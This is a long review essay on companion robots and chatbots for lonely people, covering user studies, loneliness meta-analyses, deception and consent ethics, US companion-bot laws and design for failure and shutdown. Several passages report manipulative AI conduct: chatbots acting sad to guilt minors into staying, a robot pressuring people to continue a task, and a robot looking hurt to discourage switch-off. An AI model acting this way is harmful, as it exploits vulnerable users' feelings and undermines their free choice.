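Li and Xu (2026), in *Reflecting, Evoking, and Reshaping Connection*, gave people longer to get used to a robot. Twenty students aged 18 to 25 each kept a robot called Eilik for seven days, wrote three diary entries and then gave an interview. Eilik is about five inches tall and has a screen for a face. It sneezes, pretends to make coffee, trembles when someone picks it up and may blow a kiss when someone strokes its head. It can say a few short phrases, but its makers programmed all its responses in advance.

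The students thought human companions share a history, support each other, put effort into the relationship and sometimes surprise each other. Eilik did little of this. One student complained that it was "a blank slate" each time it was switched on, however much affection it had received before. Another found spending time with people more rewarding because they "make a conscious decision to spend time with you".

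Better technology could fix the first complaint, since a robot with a memory would not start from nothing each time. The second is harder to fix. A robot that greets its owner every morning because its makers programmed it to has not chosen her company. To feel chosen, she would have to believe, or at least pretend, that it could have preferred to be elsewhere. What she takes the robot to be therefore seems to matter a great deal for this part of companionship.

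But students also valued Eilik for reasons that didn't require it to have a mind. One called it her "body double", because having it on the desk while she worked was like having somebody else in the room. Another liked not having to make herself "presentable" for it. Some vented their frustrations at Eilik because it had no feelings to hurt. Bang Chun-ja values her Hyodol doll because it never hurts her, but one student saw this as a limitation in Eilik. She thought the risk of being hurt by other people helped her grow, and that Eilik would never teach her to be vulnerable.

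Some students responded to Eilik's feelings even though they knew those feelings were artificial. One who loved children said that its frustration awakened her "motherly instinct" and made her want to help. We would expect this under the depiction theory if people can separate the machine from the character in thought but not always in feeling.

Eilik also sometimes contributed to companionship between people, whether or not it was a companion itself. One student took it to a community dinner, where people came over to see what it could do. Another renamed it Rick because she and a friend thought it looked like their friend Richie when it raised its arms. A student who had grown a little bored with Eilik found it fun again when she saw how others reacted to it.

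Many students lost interest within the week because Eilik kept repeating itself, so some of what they disliked may apply only to very simple robots. The interviewers also asked them to compare Eilik with human companions, which would have encouraged them to look for contrasts. Students who see friends every day can treat a robot as just an amusement, but an older person who sees nobody between hospital appointments may want more from it, or be content with less.

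### Ashamed of the robot

The students took Eilik out to show people, but some older people were ashamed to have a robot at home. *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* (Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues, 2025) tested a reminder system with 90 people in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands, including older adults, relatives and professional caregivers. In most cases, the older person lived for two to six weeks with Misty, a tabletop robot with large eyes on a screen. Misty spoke reminders and suggestions that caregivers had entered, and made sounds when someone touched it, but it could not respond to speech.

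Some of the older people felt that the robot marked them as needing care. One caregiver thought Lizz, a tablet character that the Dutch participants also tried, would be less embarrassing because it was less noticeable.

It is unclear when this shame began. Hofstede and colleagues first report that people expressed it when the researchers installed the robot, but later suggest that it emerges only after prolonged use. The timing matters because people who are ashamed from the start may refuse a robot they would have enjoyed, while those who become ashamed later may give up one they already like.

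The owner is ashamed because she worries about what visitors will think of her, whether or not she sees a mind in the robot. Frau Hermann, the dialysis patient, was embarrassed by her robot seal although she knew it was a machine. Pemberton and colleagues describe earlier research by Coghlan and colleagues in which older people preferred robots as tools or pets, because this protected their dignity and independence. A robot carer is more likely than a robot cat to make its owner look frail.

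Several of the older people in Hofstede and colleagues' trials said the system would be more useful to someone frailer. They may have been right, or they may have been distancing themselves from the kind of person they thought needed a robot. Others were happy to have Misty around, and some thought of it as a possible "member of the family" or expected to miss it. One Dutch participant said, "You know it is just a robot, but still, the companionship is nice."

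### Does a companion need to seem to have a mind?

The Dutch participant's remark shows that someone can enjoy a robot's company without believing it has a mind. She might still enjoy it more if she believed it had one. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) tested this idea with a chatbot, so its results are only indirect evidence about robots.

Forty-six people, recruited at places such as fairs, shops and a museum, talked to Jackie, a character on the companion app Replika. Half first read a "minded" description, in which Jackie thinks about its answers and has a warm personality based on "deep mind and emotion". The other half read a "mindless" description, in which Jackie computes answers from a database and has no mind or emotion. Everyone then chatted with the same Jackie for 15 minutes and rated it as a possible companion on two seven-point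 scales, connective coordination and eudaimonic exchange. Connective coordination measures whether people feel in step with the machine and share care and experience with it. Eudaimonic exchange measures whether its company is inspiring or fulfilling and makes people feel they are becoming better.

Describing the robot as having a mind raised ratings for coordination (p = .04) but did not reliably change ratings for self-betterment (p = .57). Both groups were sceptical, with average coordination ratings well below the midpoint of 4.

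The effect on coordination is probably about twice as large as Banks and Li report. They give the mindless group's average as 2.55 and the gap between the groups as 0.42. But 2.55 is also the average for all 46 people, and the groups were the same size, so the minded group would also have to average 2.55, leaving no gap. Their tests of how far each group fell below the midpoint imply averages of about 2.13 for the mindless group and 2.97 for the minded group. The gap is then about 0.84, which also fits the reported p-value. The printed 0.42 is probably the distance between the minded group and the overall average.

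A bigger problem is that the descriptions may not have changed much whether people saw a mind in Jackie. The researchers had planned to check this by looking for signs of a perceived mind in participants' own words, but they found no difference between the groups (p = .75), and many participants were unsure. At the end of the study, 12 of the 23 people in the minded group agreed with a description of Jackie as a warm, empathetic entity, compared with 6 of the 23 in the mindless group (p = .07). Ratings of Jackie's ability to think and feel differed in the expected direction, but too little to be reliable.

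The descriptions also differed in more than whether Jackie had a mind. In the version with a mind, Jackie offered "meaningful social connections", while in the other, engineers had built it to simulate social functions. People may have rated the first Jackie as better company because they had just read that it was good company. A fairer test would make Jackie equally warm in both descriptions and vary only whether it had a mind.

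Banks and Li also compared the ratings with what people had believed about AI before they read either description. People who thought AI could feel tended to rate Jackie higher for coordination, and people who thought AI could think tended to rate Jackie higher for self-betterment. Banks and Li take this as a sign of two routes to companionship, one through feeling and one through thinking. But the two companionship ratings were closely correlated (0.78), so the evidence for separate routes comes from the smaller part of each rating that the other doesn't share. People who like AI may also be more inclined both to believe in its abilities and to enjoy its company.

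Their last suggestion is that believing AI can think makes it seem a more beneficial companion mainly to people who already find their lives meaningful. This link was statistically significant among people with middling or high scores for meaning in life, but not among those with low scores. However, a direct test of whether the link's strength depended on those scores was not significant (p = .116). This was also the most promising of eight such tests, and the best of that many can easily look promising by chance. The idea that AI companions mostly benefit people who are already doing well therefore needs a larger study.

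### How much less lonely do people become?

A 15-minute conversation is too short to show whether a machine makes anyone less lonely. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies of older people without cognitive impairment who had used conversational machines. Nine studies used robots, and eight used voice assistants, chatbots or on-screen characters.

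Satake and colleagues pooled the changes in people's loneliness and depression after they used the machines. Loneliness improved by an average of 0.350 across ten studies (plausible range 0.180 to 0.520), and depression by 0.464 across nine (0.327 to 0.602).

Each of these numbers is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how much they varied from person to person. This lets researchers combine studies that used different questionnaires. If individual changes follow a bell curve, an average improvement of 0.350 means that about 64% of people were less lonely afterwards and 36% were lonelier. With no average change, the split would be half and half. The equivalent figure for depression is about 68%.

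These numbers depend on how closely people's scores before and after were correlated. None of the studies reported this, so Satake and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.5. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points both before and after, the standard deviation of the changes is 10 × √(2 × (1 − r)), where r is the correlation. With r at 0.5, this is 10 points, so an effect of 0.350 is a fall of 3.5 points. Satake and colleagues also tried correlations of 0.3 and 0.7 and describe the pooled results as stable, although in this example the same fall would give effects of 0.30 and 0.45 respectively.

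In seven studies that used a 15-question depression scale, scores fell by an average of 1.3 points. Satake and colleagues cite an estimate that one person's score has to change by about 1.95 points before we can be even 67% confident that the change is more than measurement error. An average fall of 1.3 points across many people can still be real, but it is modest.

Robots seemed to reduce loneliness more than the other machines (0.479 compared with 0.274). But the comparison included only four robot studies, and the plausible range for robots, 0.023 to 0.935, includes the whole range for the other machines. The results therefore don't show that having a body makes a machine better at reducing loneliness.

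### Why improvement is not proof

Only a minority of the studies provided enough data to compare users with a control group, so Satake and colleagues pooled only the changes among users. The pooled figures show that people felt better after using the robots, but they don't establish that the robots caused the improvement.

One alternative explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. A charity might offer robots to people whose loneliness is one standard deviation above average. Some are always that lonely, but others are having a bad month. If the correlation between two measurements is 0.5, the group should average only half a standard deviation above the mean next time, even without robots. That drop would be larger than the pooled improvement in loneliness. Many of the studies chose people because they lived alone,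 not because they had high scores, so the example shows only how large the problem could be.

As in the Pepper experiments, attention from researchers or good news at home could have the same effect. Participants may also want to please the people who lent them a robot. None of the 17 studies had outcomes measured by someone who didn't know which participants had used a machine. A randomly chosen comparison group, visited and questioned as often, would be subject to most of the same influences, so any extra improvement among users would be better evidence that the robot helped. Satake and colleagues note that the few controlled trials found only small differences between groups.

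The review provides almost no evidence about whether benefits depend on how people see the machine. It describes a study by Jones and colleagues, but of voice assistants rather than robots. Lonelier people were more likely to greet the device as they would a person, and those who did became less lonely over time. Satake and colleagues suggest that seeing machines as humanlike may help people feel that they have company. But people who start out lonelier have more room to improve, and regression to the mean would lower their loneliness scores whether or not they greeted the device.

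The pooled figures also don't apply to robots that use LLMs, because the only one of the 17 studies that used an LLM lacked data needed for the pooled analysis. The search for studies ended in November 2024. Zhang and Qin (2026), in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, covered studies published up to 2026 and still found that the evidence was strongest for conversational agents, voice systems and companion robots in general, and that generative AI was newer and less mature.

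The studies in the meta-analysis were also short, lasting four months at most. In one study of Hyodol dolls, owners were less depressed after three months, but the improvement was no longer evident after six. A robot companion may be in someone's home for years, so we need to know what happens once its owner is used to it.

### Five women over eighteen months

*A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) followed five women in Japan for much longer. They were aged 85 to 90 and lived alone. Three had mild cognitive impairment (problems with memory or thinking that fall short of dementia), and two had late-onset psychosis with delusions. Many studies of companion robots exclude people with these conditions.

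Each woman had a RoBoHoN, a small talking robot with a face, made by Sharp. The women had already tried it for two to five months, then spent two months without it before the main study. The researchers measured loneliness and depression just before the robot returned and four times afterwards. The women mostly used the robot by themselves, with occasional help from relatives or the research team.

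The women's conversations with the robot were often poor, and they and their relatives complained of slow, irrelevant or repetitive answers. But the women kept using the robot, which greeted them, told them the date and weather, and made small talk. The 90-year-old said its morning report gave her day a rhythm.

An 85-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease, who sometimes had hallucinations, made a cushion for the robot but also felt "watched" by it at times. In Pemberton and colleagues' terms, the robot was something like both a pet and a warden to her.

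### The animal that silenced the robot

An 87-year-old woman with late-onset psychosis used her robot every day. She was hard of hearing, and the robot probably misunderstood her at times. She found it attentive but said it occasionally "turned away" from her. When it answered badly or stopped speaking, she sometimes thought that an imaginary animal she believed was persecuting her was interfering with the robot.

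Unlike the explanations considered so far, hers attributed the robot's silence to the animal's intentions rather than the robot's. She believed the animal had interfered with the robot, as an enemy might cut a telephone line. A questionnaire that asked only about the robot's intentions would have missed this, as would one that asked her to choose between the robot being upset and being broken.

The robot did not become a persecutor in her delusions, or in those of the other woman with psychosis, an 85-year-old. This second woman's delusions continued to be about her neighbours, and she said she could "forget about the bad things while talking to the robot". When it mentioned the heat, she kept something cool beside it.

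These two cases are direct evidence that someone with persecutory delusions can live with a talking robot for a long time without coming to fear it, but they don't show that this is usual. Both women had already lived with the robot before the main study began, and its conversation was limited. A more fluent robot might behave differently, for example by agreeing that there was an animal. The 87-year-old's explanation also shows that users can make a robot's faults part of a delusion even when they trust the robot, so reliability may matter more for such users than for others.

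### When the counter went back to the start

Partway through the study, the researchers replaced their customised robots with the ordinary commercial model, which looked identical. Four of the women noticed no difference. The 85-year-old with psychosis was confused because the robot's count of days since it was first switched on had reset.

If she had thought of the robot only as a tool, an identical replacement should have been good enough. Her confusion suggests that she saw it as an individual with whom she shared a past. The depiction theory can explain this without assuming that she believed the robot had a mind. An audience can follow a character when a new actor takes over the role, but not if the character suddenly has no memory of the earlier scenes. The counter, though only a number, was part of what made the robot the same companion from one day to the next.

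### Mixed scores

The women's scores did not all change in the same direction. In the table below, the loneliness scale runs from 20 to 80 and the depression scale from 0 to 15. Higher scores mean more loneliness or depression.

| Woman | Loneliness, before → 18 months | Depression, before → 18 months | Wanted to keep the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87, late-onset psychosis | 51 → 48 | 6 → 11 | Yes |
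| 85, Parkinson's disease | 39 → 35 | 1 → 4 | Yes |
| 90, Lewy body disease | 45 → 33 | 2 → 2 | Yes |
| 85, late-onset psychosis | 47 → 45 | 2 → 3 | Yes |
| 86, Alzheimer's disease | 34 → 26 | 1 → 0 | No |

All five women were less lonely at the end than at the start, but three of the changes were small, and depression rose in three of the five. The women may also have been lonelier than normal at the first measurement, because they had just spent two months without a robot they had got used to.

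Changes in general psychiatric symptoms were also mixed. On a scale from 18 to 126, the 87-year-old's score improved from 43 to 37, while the score of the 85-year-old with psychosis worsened from 31 to 39. Nagata and colleagues describe the 85-year-old's measures as stable, which fits her loneliness and depression scores better than this one. Her delusions never involved the robot, but we can't conclude from this that her illness stayed the same.

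Events in the women's lives could explain many of the changes. The 87-year-old had severe kidney disease, and her doctors thought its progress had made her more depressed. The woman with Parkinson's disease was having trouble with people at her day centre. The woman with Alzheimer's disease began going to day care more often and had more visits from her family, which could explain why she was less lonely. Nagata and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute any of these changes to the robot alone.

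Whether the women wanted to keep the robot did not match their scores either. The woman with Alzheimer's disease had the second-largest fall in loneliness, and she agreed that the robot was better company than being alone, but she gave it back because it kept saying the same things. The 87-year-old was almost as lonely as before and considerably more depressed, yet she still wanted to keep it. Its answers were sometimes slow or mismatched, she said, "but it kept me company".

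## Design choices and the disputes over deception, dependence and loss

Designers influence what an owner thinks her robot is by choosing how affectionate it sounds, what it remembers and what it does when something goes wrong, but they can't decide it for her. They also have to plan for when she can no longer use the robot. The arguments over these choices are mostly ethical, and experiments bear on only some of them.

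### Is it deceptive to build a robot that seems to care?

In 2006, Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued against using robots to make older people feel cared for. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) reduces the Sparrows' argument to three claims: robots cannot feel real affection, people have a moral duty to see the world as it is, and people want someone to care about them. On this argument, a robot can satisfy that want only by deceiving its user into believing it cares. Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey added that older people lose dignity if they treat robot babies or animals as living beings.

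The depiction theory suggests that users who knowingly play along with a robot's character are not deceived, just as a puppeteer doesn't deceive people who know they are watching a puppet. These users have no false belief for the Sparrows to object to. But this defence applies only to people who know the character is a depiction. In a nursing home, the same robot cat might deceive one resident and amuse another who knows it is a robot.

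Others defend robots that seem to care by comparing them to professionals. Berzuk and colleagues describe Meacham and Studley's argument that we don't require nurses to feel affection for their patients, only to behave kindly, and that we could ask the same of a robot. This is fair as a point about kindness, but a nurse who feels nothing for a patient still knows what pain is and has to answer for her mistakes.

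It may be harder to find anyone who will answer for a robot's mistakes. Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, adapt an example from Wilks in which a care robot gives an older woman bad advice about what to wear and she falls ill. When someone complains, the company points to small print under which people use the robot at their own risk. Clark and Fischer expect users to hold the people behind a robot responsible. If those people can refuse responsibility, users are badly protected even when they know that the robot is a depiction.

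The philosopher John Danaher considers it worse for a robot to hide an ability it has than to seem to have one it lacks, because people let their guard down when they think nobody is watching. A robot hides an ability when it turns its eyes away but keeps filming through a camera in the side of its head. It seems to have an ability it lacks when its painted eyes appear to watch someone but it has no camera. Berzuk and colleagues object that abilities a robot only seems to have can also do harm, by making people trust it too much. For example, a woman who thinks her robot would notice if she fell might stop wearing her alarm.

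### Influence on people who know better

Berzuk and colleagues doubt that telling people how a robot works is enough to prevent deception, because social cues can affect people who know what is producing them. Even infants follow a robot's gaze, and adults see moods in a moving stick. If such reactions are partly biological, a user can know that a robot is only tracking her face and still feel that it is paying attention to her. She also expects it to follow human social rules. When two people confide in each other, both take a risk, but a robot can draw out her secrets without taking any risk itself.

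They support this with experiments in which robots influenced people. In one by Geiskkovitch and colleagues, a robot pressed participants to continue with a dull task. Nearly half kept obeying it even as they protested, although the researchers had told them they could stop at any time. Another robot adapted its script to the cultural background of passers-by and got them to help it for nearly 30% longer. Berzuk and colleagues also write that a robot persuaded people to disclose intimate information by sharing its own "secrets", but the study they cite, by Moon, is about computers.

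These experiments show that robots can put pressure on people. They do not show that understanding a robot fails to protect people from that pressure, which would require comparing participants who understood the robot with participants who did not. The participants doing the dull task knew they were free to leave, but that is different from knowing how the robot worked. Some of them said they obeyed because they believed the robot could not respond to anything unexpected. Treating it as a machine made them more obedient, much as a caller gives up arguing with an automated telephone line. People may therefore obey a robot both out of the politeness they owe a companion and because they make allowances for a machine.

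### What a user would have to consent to

If knowledge doesn't always protect people, it is unclear what they agree to when they accept a robot. Berzuk and colleagues examine this question under Canadian law, with comparisons to British and American law. A contract requires a "meeting of the minds", which means both sides must understand the essence of the agreement. Courts presume that people who meet face to face can judge whom they are dealing with. A robot is also physically present, but its user can't see what it records or where the recordings go.

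In medicine and research, consent requires people to understand what they are agreeing to. A patient who agrees to "tissue removal" without understanding that surgeons will take out a whole organ has not given properly informed consent. Similarly, an owner who agrees that her robot may store "interaction data" may not realise that this includes everything she has said about her son.

Berzuk and colleagues also compare social robot companies to bars. A bar profits from drinks that weaken its customers' judgement, so the law requires it to help keep them safe. A company that profits from people's trust in a robot might have a similar duty.

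They propose two goals for designers. The first is to reduce the mismatch between what a robot can do and what people think it can do, although they accept that every social robot involves some mismatch. The second is to protect people's freedom to decide for themselves, especially whether to interact with the robot.

The second goal helps separate acceptable from unacceptable influence. A woman can consent to a robot that makes her laugh or even cry, as she can consent to a sad film. Her consent means less if the robot looks so hurt when she reaches for the switch that she leaves it on. The Hyodol doll's line "I waited for you all day" is a borderline case, because the doll says it only once its owner is home. Its designers could remove the reproach but keep the warmth by having the doll ask what she did while she was out.

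Berzuk and colleagues support these proposals with ethical and legal arguments. They analysed no data and don't show that robots built this way would give people more freedom.

### Do the laws on AI companions cover robots?

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI system. Each state's definition of a companion determines whether its law also applies to robots.

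*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking emotional questions without being prompted and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The law neither names nor excludes robots, so whether it covers a particular robot has to be inferred from the wording. A robot that asks a woman how she feels about a quarrel with her son, and brings up her answer the next week, would seem to qualify. Paro, the robot seal, would not, because it can't hold a conversation. Robbie, the wheeled robot that leads a man with dementia through his exercises, probably wouldn't either.

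The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that California's definition is slightly broader because it doesn't refer to memory or unprompted questions. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* exempts stand-alone voice assistants only if they don't sustain a relationship with the user and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response. Companion robots are meant to do both, so a physical body alone would probably not exempt them. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* summarises Hawaii's definition, which refers to a simulated human-like relationship in the same terms as New York's.

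In October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that goes beyond notices and restricts twelve kinds of companion features for users under 18. These include simulated emotions, flattery and the use of things a child has confided earlier (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when young users abandon them, to make the users feel guilty and stay longer.

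In November, the governor also signed a five-year ban on selling AI chatbot toys, which GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) reports will begin on 22 February 2027. This law does name robots, and TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that it covers stuffed animals, dolls and robots that use the internet to hold conversations with children, as distinguished from toys that only play recorded lines.

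That distinction makes sense if the danger is that a toy will say something nobody checked, but less sense if the danger is that a child will think the toy misses her, because a recording can also include the words "I missed you."

### Notices and reminders

New York State's *Section 1702* (2025) requires a spoken or written notice at the start of an interaction that the user "is not communicating with a human". This opening notice need not be given more than once a day, but if the interaction continues, the notice must be repeated at least every three hours. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* reports that California requires three-hour reminders only for minors. In Hawaii, companies must also encourage users to take breaks during long conversations, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *Green approves bills that crack down on artificial intelligence* (2026).

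These notices suit chatbots better than robots. Someone typing messages may be unsure whether a person is answering. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, describe an experiment in which judges took the GPT-4.5 language model for a human in 73% of conversations. But the owner of a lamp-like robot or a doll can see that it isn't human, and may wonder instead whether it likes her. An earlier New York State Senate bill would have addressed this by adding that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the notice now in force leaves this out.

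With some robots, the notice could mislead the owner. A hidden operator may be choosing the robot's words, or welfare workers may receive recordings of what she says. If the robot tells her that she isn't communicating with a human, she may reasonably conclude that nobody will hear her. A notice of who can listen and when would serve her better.

Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, defends repeated reminders for a different reason. He accepts that people know they are talking to an AI, but thinks they gradually start to treat it as human anyway. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), he says a reminder interrupts this process and the emotional attachment that can come with it.

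Theories of sense-making differ on whether he is right. If people start from what they know about humans and then correct their first guess, a reminder could prompt the correction. If they are playing along with a character, the reminder only repeats what they already know, and they can resume playing along afterwards. Banks and Li's experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the descriptions it used didn't clearly change whether people saw a mind in the chatbot.

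A three-hour interval is also hard to apply to robots. In most of the studies of mental health support, conversations lasted well under half an hour, so a second notice would never have appeared. A companion robot in a kitchen may speak a few times an hour all day, and it is unclear whether that counts as one long interaction or twenty short ones. Someone with dementia could forget the notice within minutes, or be upset by it each day as if hearing it for the first time. Bores's case for reminders rests on a claim about how attachment develops, which would need testing with robots that people live with.

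### Explaining how the robot works

Besides using notices to tell people what a robot is not, designers could explain how it works. Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) tested this in an online experiment, reported in *Why robots should be technical*. They showed 122 Americans videos of a man teaching a robot the names of objects. The robot could recognise an object only by a black-and-white marker stuck to it, understood only exact phrases and needed instructions in a fixed order.

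In three of the videos, the lesson failed because the man did something the robot couldn't handle. He held the marker sideways, said "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup", or named the object before showing it. Participants had to explain what had gone wrong. The researchers had randomly divided them into four groups. One saw an instruction video about the robot's parts and limits, one saw a live display of what the robot was detecting and doing, one saw both and one saw neither.

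Overall, only the group that got both the instructions and the display did better at explaining the errors. Hindemith and colleagues suggest that people who saw just the instructions couldn't tell what the robot was doing at a given moment, while people who saw just the display didn't know what it meant. For companion robots, this suggests that a leaflet in the box isn't enough. A small sign that the robot is listening, thinking or disconnected might help, provided someone has first explained what it means.

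The experiment also gives some evidence that people who understand a robot see it as less human. Participants who explained all three errors rated the robot about 0.8 points less human-like than those who explained none. They also found it more usable, and thought it no less likeable or intelligent. But Hindemith and colleagues compared people by how many errors they explained, not by their randomly assigned groups, so people who already saw the robot as a machine may have been better at spotting mechanical faults.

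Hindemith and colleagues also chose the wording of their explanations carefully. They avoided saying that the robot "hears" its user and wrote that its microphone "is used to process speech input". Earlier work by Kaptein and colleagues found that adults preferred explanations that referred to a robot's goals. Hindemith and colleagues think such explanations give people a false idea of the robot's abilities, so the explanations users prefer may not be the most helpful.

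A robot that talks through an LLM would be harder to explain than the one in the experiment, which followed a few rules that fitted into a short video. Nobody can give an owner a comparable rule for why her robot called her son selfish, but the company could still explain what the robot stores, what it can see and why it sometimes pauses.

### Do older people prefer robots that don't pretend to be human?

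Companies may worry that such honesty will make a companion less attractive. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (October 2026) seemed reassuring. It covered a study of a chatbot, published in the journal *Innovation in Aging*, so it is only indirect evidence about robots. A team at the Singapore University of Technology and Design invited 140 people aged 60 to 89 to talk to Ami Chat, a chatbot with the cartoon face of a friendly Singaporean woman, and then asked whether they would use one like it in daily life.

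The result is narrower than the headline. *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than 'human'*, from Asia Research News, reports that people who found Ami Chat more human-like were less inclined to use it, but only when compared with people who felt equally close to it. If seeming human helps make a chatbot feel close, that closeness could attract people even as the human-likeness itself puts them off.

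*Older Adults' Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study by the same team, tested 32 people. In its statistical model, a one-unit rise in the chatbot's human-likeness was associated with a fall of 0.65 in people's intention to use it, and a one-unit rise in the closeness of the interaction was associated with an increase of 1.30. If making the chatbot one unit more human-like also made it feel half a unit closer, the two effects would cancel out (0.5 × 1.30 = 0.65). If closeness rose by more than that, people would be more inclined to use the more human-like chatbot.

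This calculation treats correlations as causes, which neither study can establish. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, so the researchers couldn't compare more and less human-like versions. They also didn't test a chatbot that claimed to be a person, and they measured only what people intended to do after one session. *Why should I use social chatbots?* reports that people were slightly more willing to use chatbots with more human-like features, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for age and gender.

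The evidence therefore supports the view that a machine can be good company without being as human-like as possible, though it doesn't show that older people prefer robots that look or sound less human. The participants were most willing to use Ami Chat when they felt confident operating it, it seemed genuine and the conversation felt close. A designer can try to provide all three while being open about what the machine is.

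### Which role should the robot play?

A designer can present the same robot as a coach, a companion, a pet or a reminder service. The choice matters, but users may not accept it. The older people Pemberton and colleagues interviewed saw devices with the same abilities in different ways, ranging from pets to wardens.

Hawaii prohibits AI companions from posing as mental health professionals, and Tobey and colleagues report that several other states have similar rules. All twelve states with companion laws also require companies to have a procedure for detecting when users talk about suicide or self-harm and referring them to help. If these laws apply to robots, the requirement covers even cheerful companions that have nothing to do with therapy. It could also be difficult to meet, because a robot that mishears its user may miss these statements.

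Some experimental evidence supports using a robot rather than a smart speaker as a coach. Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns the Robot?*, describe a study by Sayis and Gunes in which people told a robot more about themselves than they told a smart speaker during a wellbeing exercise. Their mood also improved with the robot but not with the speaker. However, people who confide more in a robot also have more to lose if its recordings reach the wrong people. Axelsson and colleagues warn that hackers could exploit this willingness to confide, and they leave open what a wellbeing robot should ask about.

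### How much should it adapt?

Once designers have chosen a role, they have to decide how far the robot should adjust to each user. Professional coaches wanted less adjustment than users did, to protect established exercises.

Axelsson and colleagues report that the two groups also saw different advantages in robots. Prospective users liked that a robot would not judge them and would be easier to reach than a human coach. Coaches valued its reliability, consistency and uniformity. A robot that rewrites an exercise for each person is less uniform, so it would lose part of what coaches valued. These preferences don't show which kind of robot would help people more.

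The disagreement is smaller if we separate remembering a person from changing the treatment. A robot could remember that a woman has a son and ask about him at the start, then lead her through a breathing exercise in exactly the words a psychologist approved. This would meet the users' wish for recognition and the coaches' wish for control. It would not satisfy someone who finds the approved words patronising, and a professional would have to decide which parts of the exercise can safely change. The Pepper experiments suggest designers could start with very little adaptation.

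Memory also has a drawback. Axelsson and colleagues held workshops in Cambridge with 22 people, who were visitors to a science festival, women at a computer science conference and researchers in the humanities. One participant said people would want a robot to recognise them, and would be disappointed to have to explain who they were again to a robot "that has supported you". Others worried that users would become attached to something that couldn't return their affection, or would trust it with too much. Recognition could spare users the disappointment of being forgotten, but it could also strengthen their attachment and lead to disappointment later.

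### Dependence and other people

Critics fear that attachment to a robot will replace human company. Nyholm et al. describe several versions of this worry. Older people may receive fewer visits once they have a care robot, and so lose some of the human contact that reduces stress and helps prevent cognitive decline. The sociologist Sherry Turkle thinks that people who replace human relationships with robots will end up isolated, because their relationships with the robots are an illusion. Participants in the Cambridge workshops were most concerned about children, and one said that robots should not stand in for parents who are away for long periods.

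The usual answer is that many users have little company to lose. A robot that talks to a woman between her niece's visits fills time she would otherwise spend alone. But the niece may visit less if the robot makes her feel less guilty about staying away. To find out, researchers would have to count visits and telephone calls as well as ask the woman how lonely she feels.

Li and colleagues' review of 58 sources lists dependence and the loss of human contact among the "reported and hypothesized" risks of chatbots. Evidence on whether companion chatbots reduce loneliness for long is still emerging. Designers may wait years for proof of harm, but if they assume harm without it, they may withhold something that helps.

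Some measures are sensible either way. A robot could suggest that its owner call her niece, and it could accept without protest when she ends a conversation. Several states already require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent manipulative engagement techniques, such as rewards for continued use, when the user is a minor. There is no obvious reason for a robot to offer such rewards to an 80-year-old either.

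### When the robot breaks or changes

Every robot will sometimes fail, and designers can choose whether it reports the failure or stays in character. A companion robot that loses its connection could tell its owner so, or it could yawn and say it needs a nap. The nap is more charming and may do no harm during a chat. But an owner who relies on the robot for medicine reminders needs to know that it has stopped working.

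Experiments suggest that robots should admit their faults. Hindemith and colleagues describe a study by Hamacher and colleagues in which people preferred a robot that showed what it was doing and sometimes failed over one that worked reliably yet showed nothing. But the message has to be specific. In Hindemith and colleagues' own videos, the robot said "Sorry, but something went wrong!" after all three kinds of error, which gave no clue to the cause. A light that means "no connection" would help a woman whose robot has gone silent more than an apology would. The robots in these studies were doing practical tasks, so it is less certain that people would want the same openness from a companion.

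A robot can also change while it is working properly. Li and colleagues point out that companies continually update chatbots' language models, instructions and memory, so an agent's personality and limits may change over time. They recommend telling users about changes that affect safety. A robot that uses such a model could change too, and its unchanged body might make the new personality more puzzling. When researchers in the Japanese case series replaced one woman's robot, even the reset day counter confused her. This is an observation of only one person, but designers should preserve the small records that owners use to recognise their companions, since doing so takes little effort.

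### When the company closes

When the company behind Jibo failed, the robots themselves announced that their servers would be shut down. This gave owners a chance to say goodbye, but it also made a business decision sound like a dying companion's farewell. The message may have upset children who heard it, though adults would have understood it as a notice about servers.

Chatbots provide more direct evidence of distress. In 2023, the company behind Replika stopped the chatbot from having erotic conversations. According to Berzuk and colleagues, users protested so strongly that the company felt it had to post information about suicide prevention. It later restored the feature for people whose relationship with their Replika had begun before the change. Users could feel this loss without believing that Replika had a mind, since people can also grieve for a routine or a character in a cancelled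 series. Losing a robot might cause less distress because the relationship is less intimate, or more because its lifeless body remains in view.

Designing for exit means planning how a robot's use will end before it reaches its first user. The company would say at the start which functions depend on its servers and how much warning owners would get before a shutdown. Without a connection, the robot could still tell the time, play music and say a few familiar phrases. Owners could save its memories in a format that another device could read. If a user is lonely or unwell, a relative or care worker would know the shutdown date in advance and could be there when the robot stopped.

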